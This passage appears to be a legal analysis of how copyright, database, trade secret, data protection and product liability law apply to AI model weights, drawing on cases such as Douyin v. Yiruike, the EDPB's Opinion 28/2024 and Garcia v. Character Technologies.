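On 15 June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, launched an effect that turns users' photos and videos into comic characters in real time. Seven weeks later a company called Yiruike added a similar effect to its own app, B612. Douyin sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and asked for more than 5 million yuan.

China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) explains that Douyin had trained its model on artists' hand-drawn characters paired with pictures of real people. The main question in the case was whether Yiruike had used that model. *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook on technology law from an office of Beijing's party committee, reports that the two effects produced pictures with the same style, facial details and even flaws. Experts also compared the models and found a close match in their structure, resolution, activation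 functions (the simple fixed functions applied between layers) and the data in their convolutional layers. Convolutional layers pass small grids of weights across a picture to pick out features such as edges.

Matching weights are much stronger evidence of copying than matching structure. Two companies can easily have the same structure, because engineers publish many of their designs. But training usually starts from random numbers, so two companies that separately train the same structure on the same pictures will normally end up with different weights. A close match in the convolutional layers' weights is therefore hard to explain except by copying. Yiruike said an outside company had developed its model independently, but could not produce adequate records of the development or training.

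A district court awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, and dismissed its other claims. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on 31 March 2025. Both courts relied on Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that requires businesses to act in good faith and follow business ethics. According to a summary of the reasoning translated in *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, also from China IP Law Update, Douyin had invested heavily in the model, which brought it users and income, while Yiruike had avoided the cost of the drawings and the training and then competed for the same users.

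According to China IP Law Update, the ruling protects the model under Article 2 "but not under Copyright Law". Neither the casebook nor the Supreme People's Court's summary explains why the copyright claim was rejected, so the case is weak evidence on whether copyright can protect weights.

Article 2 also gives Douyin less protection than ownership would. Yiruike lost because it was a competitor that took a shortcut by copying the model. A student who copied the same model for a thesis might well have won. The Beijing casebook warns judges not to treat unfair competition law as a master key for every new technology. It adds that similarities are lawful if they come from public research or legitimate improvements.

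### A program without a programmer

The US Copyright Act defines a computer program as a set of "statements or instructions" that a computer uses, directly or indirectly, to bring about a certain result. Weights bring about a result, and the word "indirectly" could cover a file that needs inference code. It is less clear that weights are statements or instructions. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe them as instructions for converting inputs into outputs, in effect a "procedure". That description helps a developer meet the definition, but section 102(b) of the Act denies copyright to any procedure, process or method of operation.

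Ordinary programs avoid this exclusion because copyright covers the way a programmer has written out a procedure but leaves the procedure itself free for others to use. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a federal appeals court held that this protection extends to object code, even though people can't readily read it. A developer could argue that weights should be treated the same way, since anyone who downloads them copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something programmers wrote by hand. Nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights for the training algorithm to translate.

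Henderson and Lemley's main objection to copyright in weights is the lack of a human author. The US Copyright Office registers a work only if a person had creative control over it and "actually formed" its expressive elements. It compares a prompt for an image generator to instructions for a commissioned artist, which don't make the customer the author of the painting. Henderson and Lemley think that choosing the training data and methods is at least as far removed from the individual weights as a prompt is from an image, and conclude that copyright probably doesn't protect weights in most cases.

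The best argument on the other side may be a comparison with photography. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, the costume and the lighting, although the camera formed the image. Developers similarly choose the inputs to training, examine the results and try again. Kluwer Copyright Blog suggests that such high-level control could be enough for authorship, but notes that training results are often unpredictable and impossible to interpret.

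Douyin's filter fits the comparison with photography better than a general language model does. Artists drew the training pictures, and engineers kept adjusting the model. But their creative choices show far more in the pictures the model produces than in its weights. Nobody can look at a convolutional layer and see whether it came out as intended, as a photographer can with a print.

The network that GPT-6 Astra wrote to play Breakout comes closer to a written program, but an AI model wrote it, so it also fails the human authorship test. A person who sets b to −1.5 in the two-key vault passes that test, but a single number is too little to count as a work.

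European law leads to a similar result. The EU's Software Directive protects a program if it is the author's own intellectual creation. Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie or Machine Learning Models* accepts that a model might be such a program but doubts that anyone can usually claim to be its author. Even if someone could, copyright would cover only the particular arrangement inside the model, not what the model does, which is the valuable part. The owner could act against someone who copies the whole file, but not against a competitor who trains a different model to do the same job.

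Kluwer Copyright Blog regards the functional nature of weights as the hardest obstacle to copyright. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a component isn't original if its technical function dictates its expression, and a weight can only be expressed as a number. But function doesn't dictate which numbers a file contains. Many different values of b make the vault unit compute AND. In a larger network, an engineer can reorder the units in a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A layer of 10 units can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders. Function therefore leaves plenty of room for choice, but the random starting numbers and the training algorithm determine the values, so the lack of an author is still a problem.

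### A database of numbers

The EU's database right does not require an author. It gives the maker of a database 15 years of protection if they made a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The database must be a collection of independent items, arranged systematically or methodically, that people can access individually.

Weights are easy to access individually, since software can look up any weight by its position. It is harder to show that they are independent. The Court of Justice has said that items are independent if they keep their informative value when separated. It later accepted that a topographical map can be a database, and said that an item's value to any interested third party counts. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, this test is broad enough to include weights. Drazdauskas (2025), in *Artificial neural network as an object of legal relationships*,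 also concludes that weights are separable, individually accessible and valuable on their own.

That last claim is hard to accept for most weights. A walker can still use a single point taken from a map to find the church, but nobody can learn anything about the vault from the number −1.5 alone. The claim fits a language model's embedding table better. The table holds a row of numbers for each piece of text in the vocabulary, and engineers can use the rows on their own, for instance to measure how similar two words are. A court could therefore find a database inside a weight file without treating the whole file as one.

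The investment test is a bigger problem. In cases about horse races and football fixtures, the Court of Justice counted money spent on finding existing material but not money spent on creating it. Developers spend most of their training budget on creating new numbers. However, a Kluwer Copyright Blog post argues that the weights represent information that was already in the training data, so training might count as collecting or arranging that information.

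This argument is risky for a developer, because telling a court that its weights are the training data in another form would help copyright owners such as GEMA prove that the model contains their works. Henderson and Lemley see the same risk for a developer that claims its model is a compressed store of its own writings.

If a European court accepted the argument, the database right would let the developer object when others copied or distributed a substantial part of the weights, including in a fine-tuned version. A large enough investment in retraining could start a new 15-year term. But only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, so an American or Chinese developer could not.

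The United States has no equivalent. American copyright protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively. Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping whatever is available on the internet qualifies, or that a copyright in the dataset would extend to a model trained on it.

### A secret, until someone publishes it

Closed weights fit trade secret law much better. In most countries, information qualifies if it is secret, it is valuable because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. Programs and data can both qualify, whether or not a person wrote them.

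In a Chinese case, a manufacturer of industrial compressors had software for selecting a compressor design and numerical data about impellers, the rotating parts. Two employees helped to found a competing business while still working for the manufacturer, and the new business used both the software and the data. The Supreme People's Court found that neither was usable without the other, treated both as technical secrets, and awarded about 166 million yuan. Weights are less closely tied to one program, since several inference programs can run the same file, but that doesn't make them less secret.

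Hosting a model helps keep its weights secret because customers receive only the answers. *The Jungle Bird* cites OpenAI's control of access to GPT-3 as one reason developers don't need a new right. Shao (邵永乐, 2025), however, wants a future Chinese AI law to define developers' rights, in *欧盟人工智能大模型的知识产权保护路径及中国方案*. A company that puts a model inside a phone app has less practical control because every user receives the file. It may find secrecy hard to prove, and a claim like Douyin's may then be its best option.

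Publishing weights ends their secrecy. The Beijing casebook includes a dispute over 1,505 hours of recorded Mandarin speech. The company that collected the recordings had published 200 hours on its website, and another company then offered those hours for download. The courts held that the published recordings were no longer a trade secret, and that their selection and arrangement were not original enough for copyright. The first company still won 100,000 yuan in damages for unfair competition.

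An open-weight developer can still keep secret whatever it hasn't published, such as its training data and training code. Drazdauskas also includes hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, if they are neither public nor obvious to specialists. Some hyperparameters are in the configuration file that comes with the weights, so those are public.

After a leak, the developer can sue the person responsible, but will have more trouble suing people who innocently find the file online. When the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, the company sent GitHub a copyright takedown notice. If Henderson and Lemley are right about weights, Meta may not have had a copyright to enforce.

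### Licences for files that nobody may own

A copyright licence is permission with conditions. Anyone who copies a program without permission infringes the copyright, so the owner can sue a stranger who ignores the conditions, even if they never had a contract. If weights have no copyright, nobody needs permission to copy them once they are public. The licence can then work only as a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it.

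Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence for its Llama models. Suppose a student accepts Meta's terms, downloads a Llama model and posts the file elsewhere without the terms. A company with a billion monthly users then downloads that copy. Meta can sue the company if it owns a copyright in the weights. Otherwise, it may have a claim only against the student, and then only if posting the file broke the contract. Henderson and Lemley say people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing.

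Even a user who clicked "accept" may have a defence. Under the American doctrine of preemption, federal copyright law can override a state-law claim that is equivalent to a copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley expect terms that forbid users to build competing models to be the most vulnerable. Terms against impersonation or malicious code are more likely to survive, because they protect interests other than control over copying. Preemption could also defeat an American claim modelled on Douyin's.

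The inference code offers developers little help. It probably has copyright, but users can run the weights with someone else's code.

As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order for a breach of its terms, though some had suspended accounts. They suggest that developers have mixed interests because many collected their training data from websites whose own terms forbid scraping, and would not benefit from a ruling that made such terms easier to enforce.

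Licence terms may deter a company with a legal department, but they give the developer little power over an anonymous user with a re-uploaded copy. This is a problem for governments that rely on licences to prevent misuse. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires certain terms to accompany models. When American officials asked in 2024 whether open models could endanger people's rights and safety, Meta pointed to the uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibits.

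Permissive licences depend less on whether anyone can own the weights. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026) describes OpenMDW 1.1, which the Linux Foundation released in May 2026. The licence grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights in one document, so a user doesn't have to know which of them exist. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation thinks a weight file is "basically data" and contains no copyrightable works. If he is right, the copyright part of the licence grants nothing, but the user is still free to copy the file.

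One condition in OpenMDW does depend on whether someone owns the weights. The licence ends for anyone who files or joins a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright. A novelist who sued because the model had memorised a book would lose the licence, but would not need one to use the weights if nobody had rights in them.

Other rights could strengthen licences. The EU database right would let a European developer enforce its terms against people who had never agreed to them. In the Mandarin speech case, the Chinese courts treated compliance with the open licence as an important test of whether the second company had followed business ethics. That gives a licence some force beyond contract law, though mainly against other businesses.

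Fedora, the free operating system, needed a working classification for weights before any court had settled these questions. Its legal guidelines define "content" as anything that is "not clearly code, documentation, fonts or firmware". In *AI/ML Model and Pre-Trained Weight Packaging in Fedora*, Richard Fontana (2024), the Red Hat lawyer whose message the first section quoted, recommended treating pre-trained weights as content. Fedora accepts a licence that forbids modification if it covers content, but not if it covers code. Under his recommendation, volunteers could package weights whose licence was acceptable for content. When asked whether volunteers also had to check the training data, Fontana advised caution at first and a case-by-case approach, but he thought Fedora was unlikely to reject weights because of what a developer disclosed, or didn't disclose, about training.

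Fontana had thought that Fedora's engineering committee might want to treat weights like object code, but the committee apparently preferred not to take a position. Fontana also doubted that the label mattered much in practice. That seems right for Fedora, which only needs to know whether it may distribute the file. A permissive licence from the developer normally settles that question with respect to the developer's own rights.

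## Whether weights are personal data

A developer's licence cannot determine the rights of the people whose details were in the training data. In the EU those rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Storing such information counts as processing, so if a weight file is personal data, the GDPR applies even if nobody runs the model.

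Two official bodies reached different conclusions in 2024. In July, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, because the model contains none. In December, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, answered a request from the Irish authority. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant.

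### Tokens that refer to nobody

HmbBfDI's argument starts with how a model handles text. A tokenizer cuts "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these pieces refers to anybody. The weights record, for example, that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, as in *Mühe*, German for "effort". The authority regards this as a pattern in the language, not information about Mia Müller.

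The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. The authority argues that each of these points to a particular person or to something of theirs, and that weights do not. It also rejects a comparison with encrypted text, because no key turns weights back into the full training data. Denmark's authority took a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

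If weights contain no personal data because no single token refers to a person, then neither does a text file. It stores "Mia Müller" as ten characters, none of which refers to anybody, and the information is in their order. The Hamburg data protection authority could reply that a text file fixes the order, while a model only makes some orders more likely than others. That is true of most names. But if a model has memorised a passage, its weights fix the order too, which is roughly why the Munich judges found song lyrics in OpenAI's weights.

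HmbBfDI knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but doubted that this proved storage in the legal sense. It argued that a model can produce a correct detail by coincidence, and that extraction usually takes a deliberate attack. One research team put the cost of its attack at 200 dollars, but the authority said this covered only the 25 million queries, not the expertise, the staff time or the comparison with nine terabytes of training data. It added that bypassing a developer's safeguards might be illegal in Germany.

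Researchers need the training data to count how much of it they have extracted from a model, but Mia Müller or a neighbour could recognise her address without searching nine terabytes of text.

### The Board's two likelihoods

The European Data Protection Board agrees that a model usually has no records that someone could pick out, only parameters that represent probabilities. But it says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in those parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Whether the weights are personal data depends on whether anyone can recover that information.

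A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it is insignificant for every person in the training data, and so is the likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, whether intentionally or not. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology.

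The Board also counts what can be inferred from a model. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of its cancer patients. An outsider who can work out that a certain man's record was in the training data learns that he had cancer, even if the model never outputs his name. HmbBfDI disregarded such attacks because they show what a developer used for training, not what the model stores.

Some models can't count as anonymous because they are designed to contain information about a particular person, such as a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone to imitate their voice. For other models, the developer has to supply evidence of anonymity, such as the results of simulated attacks and the ratio of training data to parameters. A developer that can't document its claim that a model is anonymous may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

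HmbBfDI and the Board cite the same paragraph of *Breyer*, a 2016 ruling on IP addresses. In it, the Court of Justice said that people are not identifiable if identifying them is illegal or takes disproportionate effort, so that the risk of identification appears insignificant. HmbBfDI relies on the effort and the possible illegality, whereas the Board relies on the remaining risk. The difference matters if weights leak, because the law is unlikely to deter a thief, and the Board expects developers to consider unintended access.

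### One birth date, two tests

Suppose Anna Berg, a private person, was born on 14 March 1983, and her rowing club once put the date on its website. A developer trained a chatbot on data that included the page. A user now asks the chatbot, which has no web access, when Anna Berg of that club was born, and it gives the right date.

Anna asked only about herself, so she can be fairly sure that the date came from the training data and was not a lucky guess. Sixty years contain about 22,000 dates, so a blind guess would be right once in 22,000 attempts, or once in about 3,650 if the question gave away her decade of birth. Someone who tried 22,000 names, however, should expect a lucky hit.

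If a chatbot's answer states a fact about an identifiable woman, the answer is personal data and the GDPR applies to it. On the Hamburg data protection authority's approach, the weights that produced the answer are still not personal data, so a company that only stored them would have no duties to her under the GDPR.

The model is not anonymous under the Board's test, because anyone might type a question into it and the chance of obtaining the date that way is not insignificant. The test has to hold for everybody in the training data, so one person's date is enough to fail it. Even a wrong date might count as personal data, since the Board recognises that personal data recovered from a model can be inaccurate.

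If the developer adds a filter that blocks birth dates, queries become much less likely to produce the date, but anyone who has the file can run the model without the filter. The Board therefore wants authorities to consider direct access to the model as well as queries, and accepts that a model available only to employees may be judged differently from a public one. Weights that are anonymous on a locked-down server could become personal data if they are posted for download.

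| | HmbBfDI | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's birth date | Personal data in the chatbot's answer only | Personal data in the model too |
| An attack that recovers data | Proves little if it is illegal or takes too much effort | Counts if someone is reasonably likely to try it |
| Keeping the file without running it | Not processing | Processing, unless the model is anonymous |
| Using a model whose training was unlawful | Lawful as far as the training is concerned | Possibly unlawful, unless the model is anonymous |

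### Who has to answer Anna

Under Hamburg's approach, Anna should write to the company or public body that runs the chatbot. That organisation must give her access to her personal data in the chatbot's inputs and outputs, and correct or delete it there. She can also ask the developer about the training data, but she has no rights over the finished model.

Under the Board's opinion, the duties fall on every "controller", meaning an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The developer is normally the controller for training, and a company that adopts the model is a controller for its own use. That company has to check, in proportion to the risk, whether the developer trained the model lawfully. If the developer has to erase Anna's data, it may also have to notify the companies it supplied, but with an open-weight model it usually won't know who they are.

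To answer Anna's request for access, the developer can search its training data for her name and ask the model about her. If the model doesn't answer, that shows only that those questions failed. The EDPB suggests letting people report the circumstances in which a model revealed their data, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and try to make the model unlearn the data.

Deletion could mean several things:

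- *Filtering.* This is enough on Hamburg's approach, because only the output matters. The Board lists filters among the measures that reduce the harm, which isn't the same as accepting them as erasure. A filter for one person also has to recognise her, so the company ends up keeping a list of people who wanted to be forgotten.
- *Unlearning or retraining.* Further training can make a model less likely to give the date, although it may not remove every trace. Training a new model without the rowing club's page would remove the date more reliably, but at great cost.
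- *Destroying the model.* The Board says authorities can order this if the training was unlawful and erasing part of the dataset isn't possible. They have to weigh the gravity of the infringement, the risk to people, the amount of data and the cost.

An authority would be unlikely to order the destruction of a general language model over one birth date, but it might well order the destruction of a small model trained on stolen medical records.

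### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models without asking what the weights contain. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had misled users about facial recognition, used their photos to develop it, and kept photos after people had deactivated their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and certain face embeddings, which are numbers that describe a particular person's face, as well as any models or algorithms it had developed, even in part, with users' biometric information.

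The order therefore treated the models as something the company had gained by mistreating its users. The FTC didn't have to show that anyone could recover a face from them. It used the same remedy in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, for collecting children's data through a diet app without proper parental consent. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models built from images it had collected in its shops for facial recognition, and to tell third parties to do the same. That complaint was mainly about careless use of the technology, which had led staff to accuse innocent customers of shoplifting.

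This approach would give Anna almost the opposite result from the European one. The FTC could demand the model's deletion if the developer had obtained her data by deception, even if the model never output her birth date. But she would have no such remedy if the developer had broken no rule in collecting the rowing club's page, however often the model output the date.

The approach avoids the technical argument about storage, but it may be hard to apply to a large language model. Everalbum's models served one purpose and depended heavily on the photos. Deleting a general model because a tiny part of its training data was improper would be a much harsher penalty. These were also settlements, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed the remedy on a company that refused.

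The EDPB comes close to the American approach when it allows authorities to order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model. But it adds that unlawful training should not affect the later use of a model that is truly anonymous, so the legal outcome in Europe still depends partly on what the weights contain.

### What has changed since the opinion

Other German authorities have not followed Hamburg's reasoning. Baden-Wuerttemberg's authority accepted in October 2024 that people may be identifiable from data stored as numbers, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) wrote that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

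In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. It can be personal data for a hospital that has the key to the codes, but not for a laboratory that has no realistic way to identify the patients. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) had already proposed a similar approach for models, in which the answer depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. This approach would help a company whose model had memorised patient numbers, but it would do little for the developer in Anna's case, because the user already has her name.

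The European Commission proposed writing this relative test into the GDPR in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, urged legislators to reject the new definition, arguing that it went beyond the court's rulings and would weaken protection (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October and kept the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But it added an article under which pseudonymised data is not personal for a third party who can't identify anyone from it, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

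Another part of the package would confirm that developers can rely on their "legitimate interest" to process personal data for AI, without asking for consent. A Council draft dropped this provision in May, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) notes, but the October text restored it. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that such processing would become lawful almost automatically. Cornelißen points out that companies would still have to weigh their interest against the interests of the people whose data they use. If noyb is right, authorities will seldom be able to find training unlawful, so they will have fewer grounds for ordering a model's deletion.

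The proposal's rules on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, come closest to settling what weights contain. The Commission's text, reproduced by CED (2026), an association of European dentists, would require developers to remove sensitive data they find in a dataset "or in the AI system or AI model". That wording makes sense only if a model can contain personal data, which Hamburg denied.

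The Commission also wrote, in a passage quoted by Pinsent Masons, that if removing "memorised" data would mean re-engineering the model, the developer should instead stop the data from influencing outputs or reaching third parties. The Council's version seems stricter, since Cornelißen says it allows this fallback only when deletion is technically impossible. Either version would let the provider of a hosted model keep the weights and rely on a filter. An open-weight developer would have more trouble, because publishing the weights also gives third parties the memorised data.

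The fallback would apply to a diagnosis but not to Anna's birth date, which isn't sensitive data in this sense. None of this is law yet. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and it can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that.

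## Whether a model is a product when it causes harm

Data protection law protects the people whose details went into a model, while product liability law protects the people a model injures. Someone hurt by a defective product has to prove the defect, the injury and that one caused the other, but usually not that the maker was careless. Someone hurt by wrong information usually has to prove carelessness too, and some publishers have no duty to check what they publish.

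Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that describes pictures. A second company fine-tunes the model on photographs of mushrooms and sells the new weights to a third, which uses them in a phone app it sells to foragers. A woman in Austria photographs a death cap, the app identifies it as an edible species, and she eats it and needs a liver transplant. Which of the three companies she can sue depends partly on whether a file of weights is a product.

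### Software is a product, information is not

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 liability law and applies to products first supplied in the EU from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old law covers only products supplied before that date, so neither law would have covered a product first supplied that day. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

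The directive defines a product as any movable thing, including electricity, raw materials, software and "digital manufacturing files". It doesn't define software, but one of its recitals, which explain the binding text, lists operating systems, firmware, computer programs, applications and AI systems as examples. Software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet. A company that hosts a chatbot therefore can't avoid liability by pointing out that no customer received a copy, the argument that caused Commerce much difficulty over Fable.

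Under the same recital, information is not a product, so the rules don't cover the content of e-books and media files, or "the mere source code of software". The Court of Justice of the European Union had reached a similar conclusion under the old law in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatism to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice, not in the printed paper. She could still bring a claim based on fault.

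The app company would have a weak argument if it compared its wrong answer to the horseradish column. A newspaper is equally well made whether the columnist writes "hours" or "minutes", whereas an app for identifying mushrooms works badly if it can't recognise a death cap. A general chatbot that repeats a wrong figure from a website is closer to the newspaper. The directive doesn't define the boundary between the two cases.

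### Which word fits a weight file?

The directive never mentions weights, and its list of examples includes AI systems but not models. The mushroom app is clearly software, but the two weight files behind it are harder to classify.

One argument for calling weights software is that the recital gives software's ability to cause damage "through its execution" as a reason for regulating it, and weights can cause damage that way once inference code runs them. An executable made with llamafile, which combines weights with inference code, would count as software on almost any view. It would be odd if a publisher could turn that product into information by removing the inference code.

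The publisher's best argument is that the directive excludes source code. It treats source code by itself as information, even though a programmer can often turn it into a working program in minutes. A weight file also needs other software before it can hurt anyone.

But people can learn from reading source code, as they can from an e-book, and hardly anyone can learn anything from reading weights. The rule on digital manufacturing files also counts against the publisher. A design for a 3D printer is a file of data that does nothing until a printer reads it, and the directive makes it a product because it lets a machine produce a physical object. Weights that control a factory robot might meet that definition, but the mushroom weights don't. The legislators could have written the rule to cover every file that controls a machine, and they didn't.

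Courts may be able to avoid this argument, because the directive has a third category, the component. A component is any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product or connected with it. Some digital services also count, such as a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. If supplying information like this can be a component, so can the weights in an app, and a court needn't decide whether they are a program.

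The directive makes the "manufacturer" of a defective component liable, but defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product. A publisher could argue that if weights are not a product, they have no manufacturer. However, a recital requires the component to be a product itself in one situation, where someone adds it outside the control of the main product's manufacturer. That suggests it needn't be one when the manufacturer builds it in, as the app company did.

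### Who pays for the death cap

| | Weights are software | Weights are only a component | Weights are only information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the open weights | Liable if it supplied them commercially and they were already defective | The same, once a company builds them into a product | Liable only if at fault |
| Fine-tuning company | Liable as maker of the modified weights | Liable if its weights made the app defective | Liable only if at fault |
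| App company | Liable for the app | Liable for the app | Liable for the app |

The app company faces liability on every reading. Its app is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a warning to consult an expert isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. The company can't exclude its liability to her in the terms of use. She can claim for her injury and lost income, but the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as money lost by following a chatbot's tax advice.

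If more than one company is liable, an injured person can claim the whole sum from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. Whether the weights count as a product may therefore matter most when the app company is too small to pay.

#### The company that fine-tuned

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety law can set the threshold for a substantial change. Where it doesn't, a change is substantial only if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

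Turning a general picture model into a guide to edible mushrooms changes its purpose and adds an obvious hazard. But open-weight publishers expect people to fine-tune their models. If the publisher's risk assessment foresaw specialised versions like this one, the change might not be substantial. That would probably not protect the fine-tuning company from liability, because it developed and sold its own weights. The publisher, however, could find it harder to argue that the fine-tuned model was somebody else's product.

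A company that modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the damage came from a part the modification didn't affect. This works well for machines, where a garage that fits a new engine can show that the old brakes failed. But if a model misidentifies a death cap mushroom, nobody can say which of its billions of weights caused the error, and fine-tuning may have changed all of them.

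The woman's expert could run the original model on the same photograph, since its weights are public. If the original identifies the death cap correctly, the fine-tuning probably introduced the error. If it makes the same mistake, the publisher may also be at fault. Even then, the fine-tuning company could hardly argue that mushroom recognition was a part of the model unaffected by its changes, because it was paid to improve that part.

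#### The publisher

The publisher has a good defence if the fault lies in the app's design. A component maker isn't liable when the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions. The publisher can argue that nobody should have used a general image model to decide what to eat.

A model may also be exempt altogether, because the directive excludes free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply non-commercially. A university laboratory that posts weights for other researchers should therefore not be liable. If a company builds those weights into a product, the company is liable for their defects, not the laboratory.

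Software supplied free of charge can still be commercial. Software supplied in return for personal data is commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A business that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid hosting could also be acting commercially, though the directive doesn't mention this case.

Many open-weight models may also not be "open source" in the directive's sense. The recital describes software whose source code is openly shared and which users can freely use, change and redistribute. Meta's special terms for very large companies don't fit that description well. If weights are not source code, as Allbery and Schneier hold, most open-weight models would not meet it.

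The exemption covers only software, so a publisher can't consistently rely on it while calling its weights information. A non-commercial publisher doesn't need the exemption, because anyone who never supplied a product in the course of business has a separate defence.

### Updates and proof

A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that appeared after it supplied the product. That defence fails if the defect comes from software still under its control, including an update. A company that hosts a model therefore stays responsible for defects in any new weights it installs.

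An open-weight publisher can't update the copies people have downloaded, and the directive accepts that makers shouldn't be liable for a missing safety update if supplying or installing it is beyond their control. (It doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, though other EU law puts security duties on sellers of software.) This reasoning doesn't cover an error that was already in the file when it was published. The maker could only argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best knowledge available at the time, which would be hard to defend if testing the model on mushroom photographs would have revealed the mistake.

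The rules on proof suit weights better than the definitions do. Once the woman has made a plausible claim, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results or training photographs. If they refuse, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. A recital gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

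### An American case about mushrooms

American product liability law comes mostly from the states, and few precedents deal with software. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit applied California law to a case about a book. Two mushroom enthusiasts had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. Both needed liver transplants, and they sued the book's American publisher.

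The judges held that only the book as a physical object, not the ideas in it, could be a product. They feared that liability without fault would stop people from sharing ideas. The plaintiffs proposed a narrower rule for books that teach people to do dangerous things, but the judges saw no way to keep such a rule from covering other kinds of advice. The negligence claim also failed, because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

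The plaintiffs then compared the encyclopedia to the charts that pilots use, which several courts had treated as products. The judges replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was like a book about how to use a compass. The maker of a faulty compass can be liable for injuries it causes. The judges added that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be a product, but this was a passing remark in a case that did not involve software.

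By this reasoning, the forager's app is closer to the compass than to the encyclopedia, because she points it at a mushroom and takes a reading. If she had asked a general chatbot how to recognise edible mushrooms, the answer would have been much more like a page of the encyclopedia. The same weights could have produced both answers, so the distinction in *Winter* can be applied to a particular use of a model but not to the weights file itself.

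### Garcia and the design of a chatbot

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to apply the distinction to a chatbot app in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, mostly with chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling decided only which claims could go ahead.

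The defendants said that Character.AI was a service. The judge noted that courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products, and that they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. But a Florida trial court had found the taxi app Lyft to be a product in a case where a victim hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. That claim was about a defect in the app, not ideas in it.

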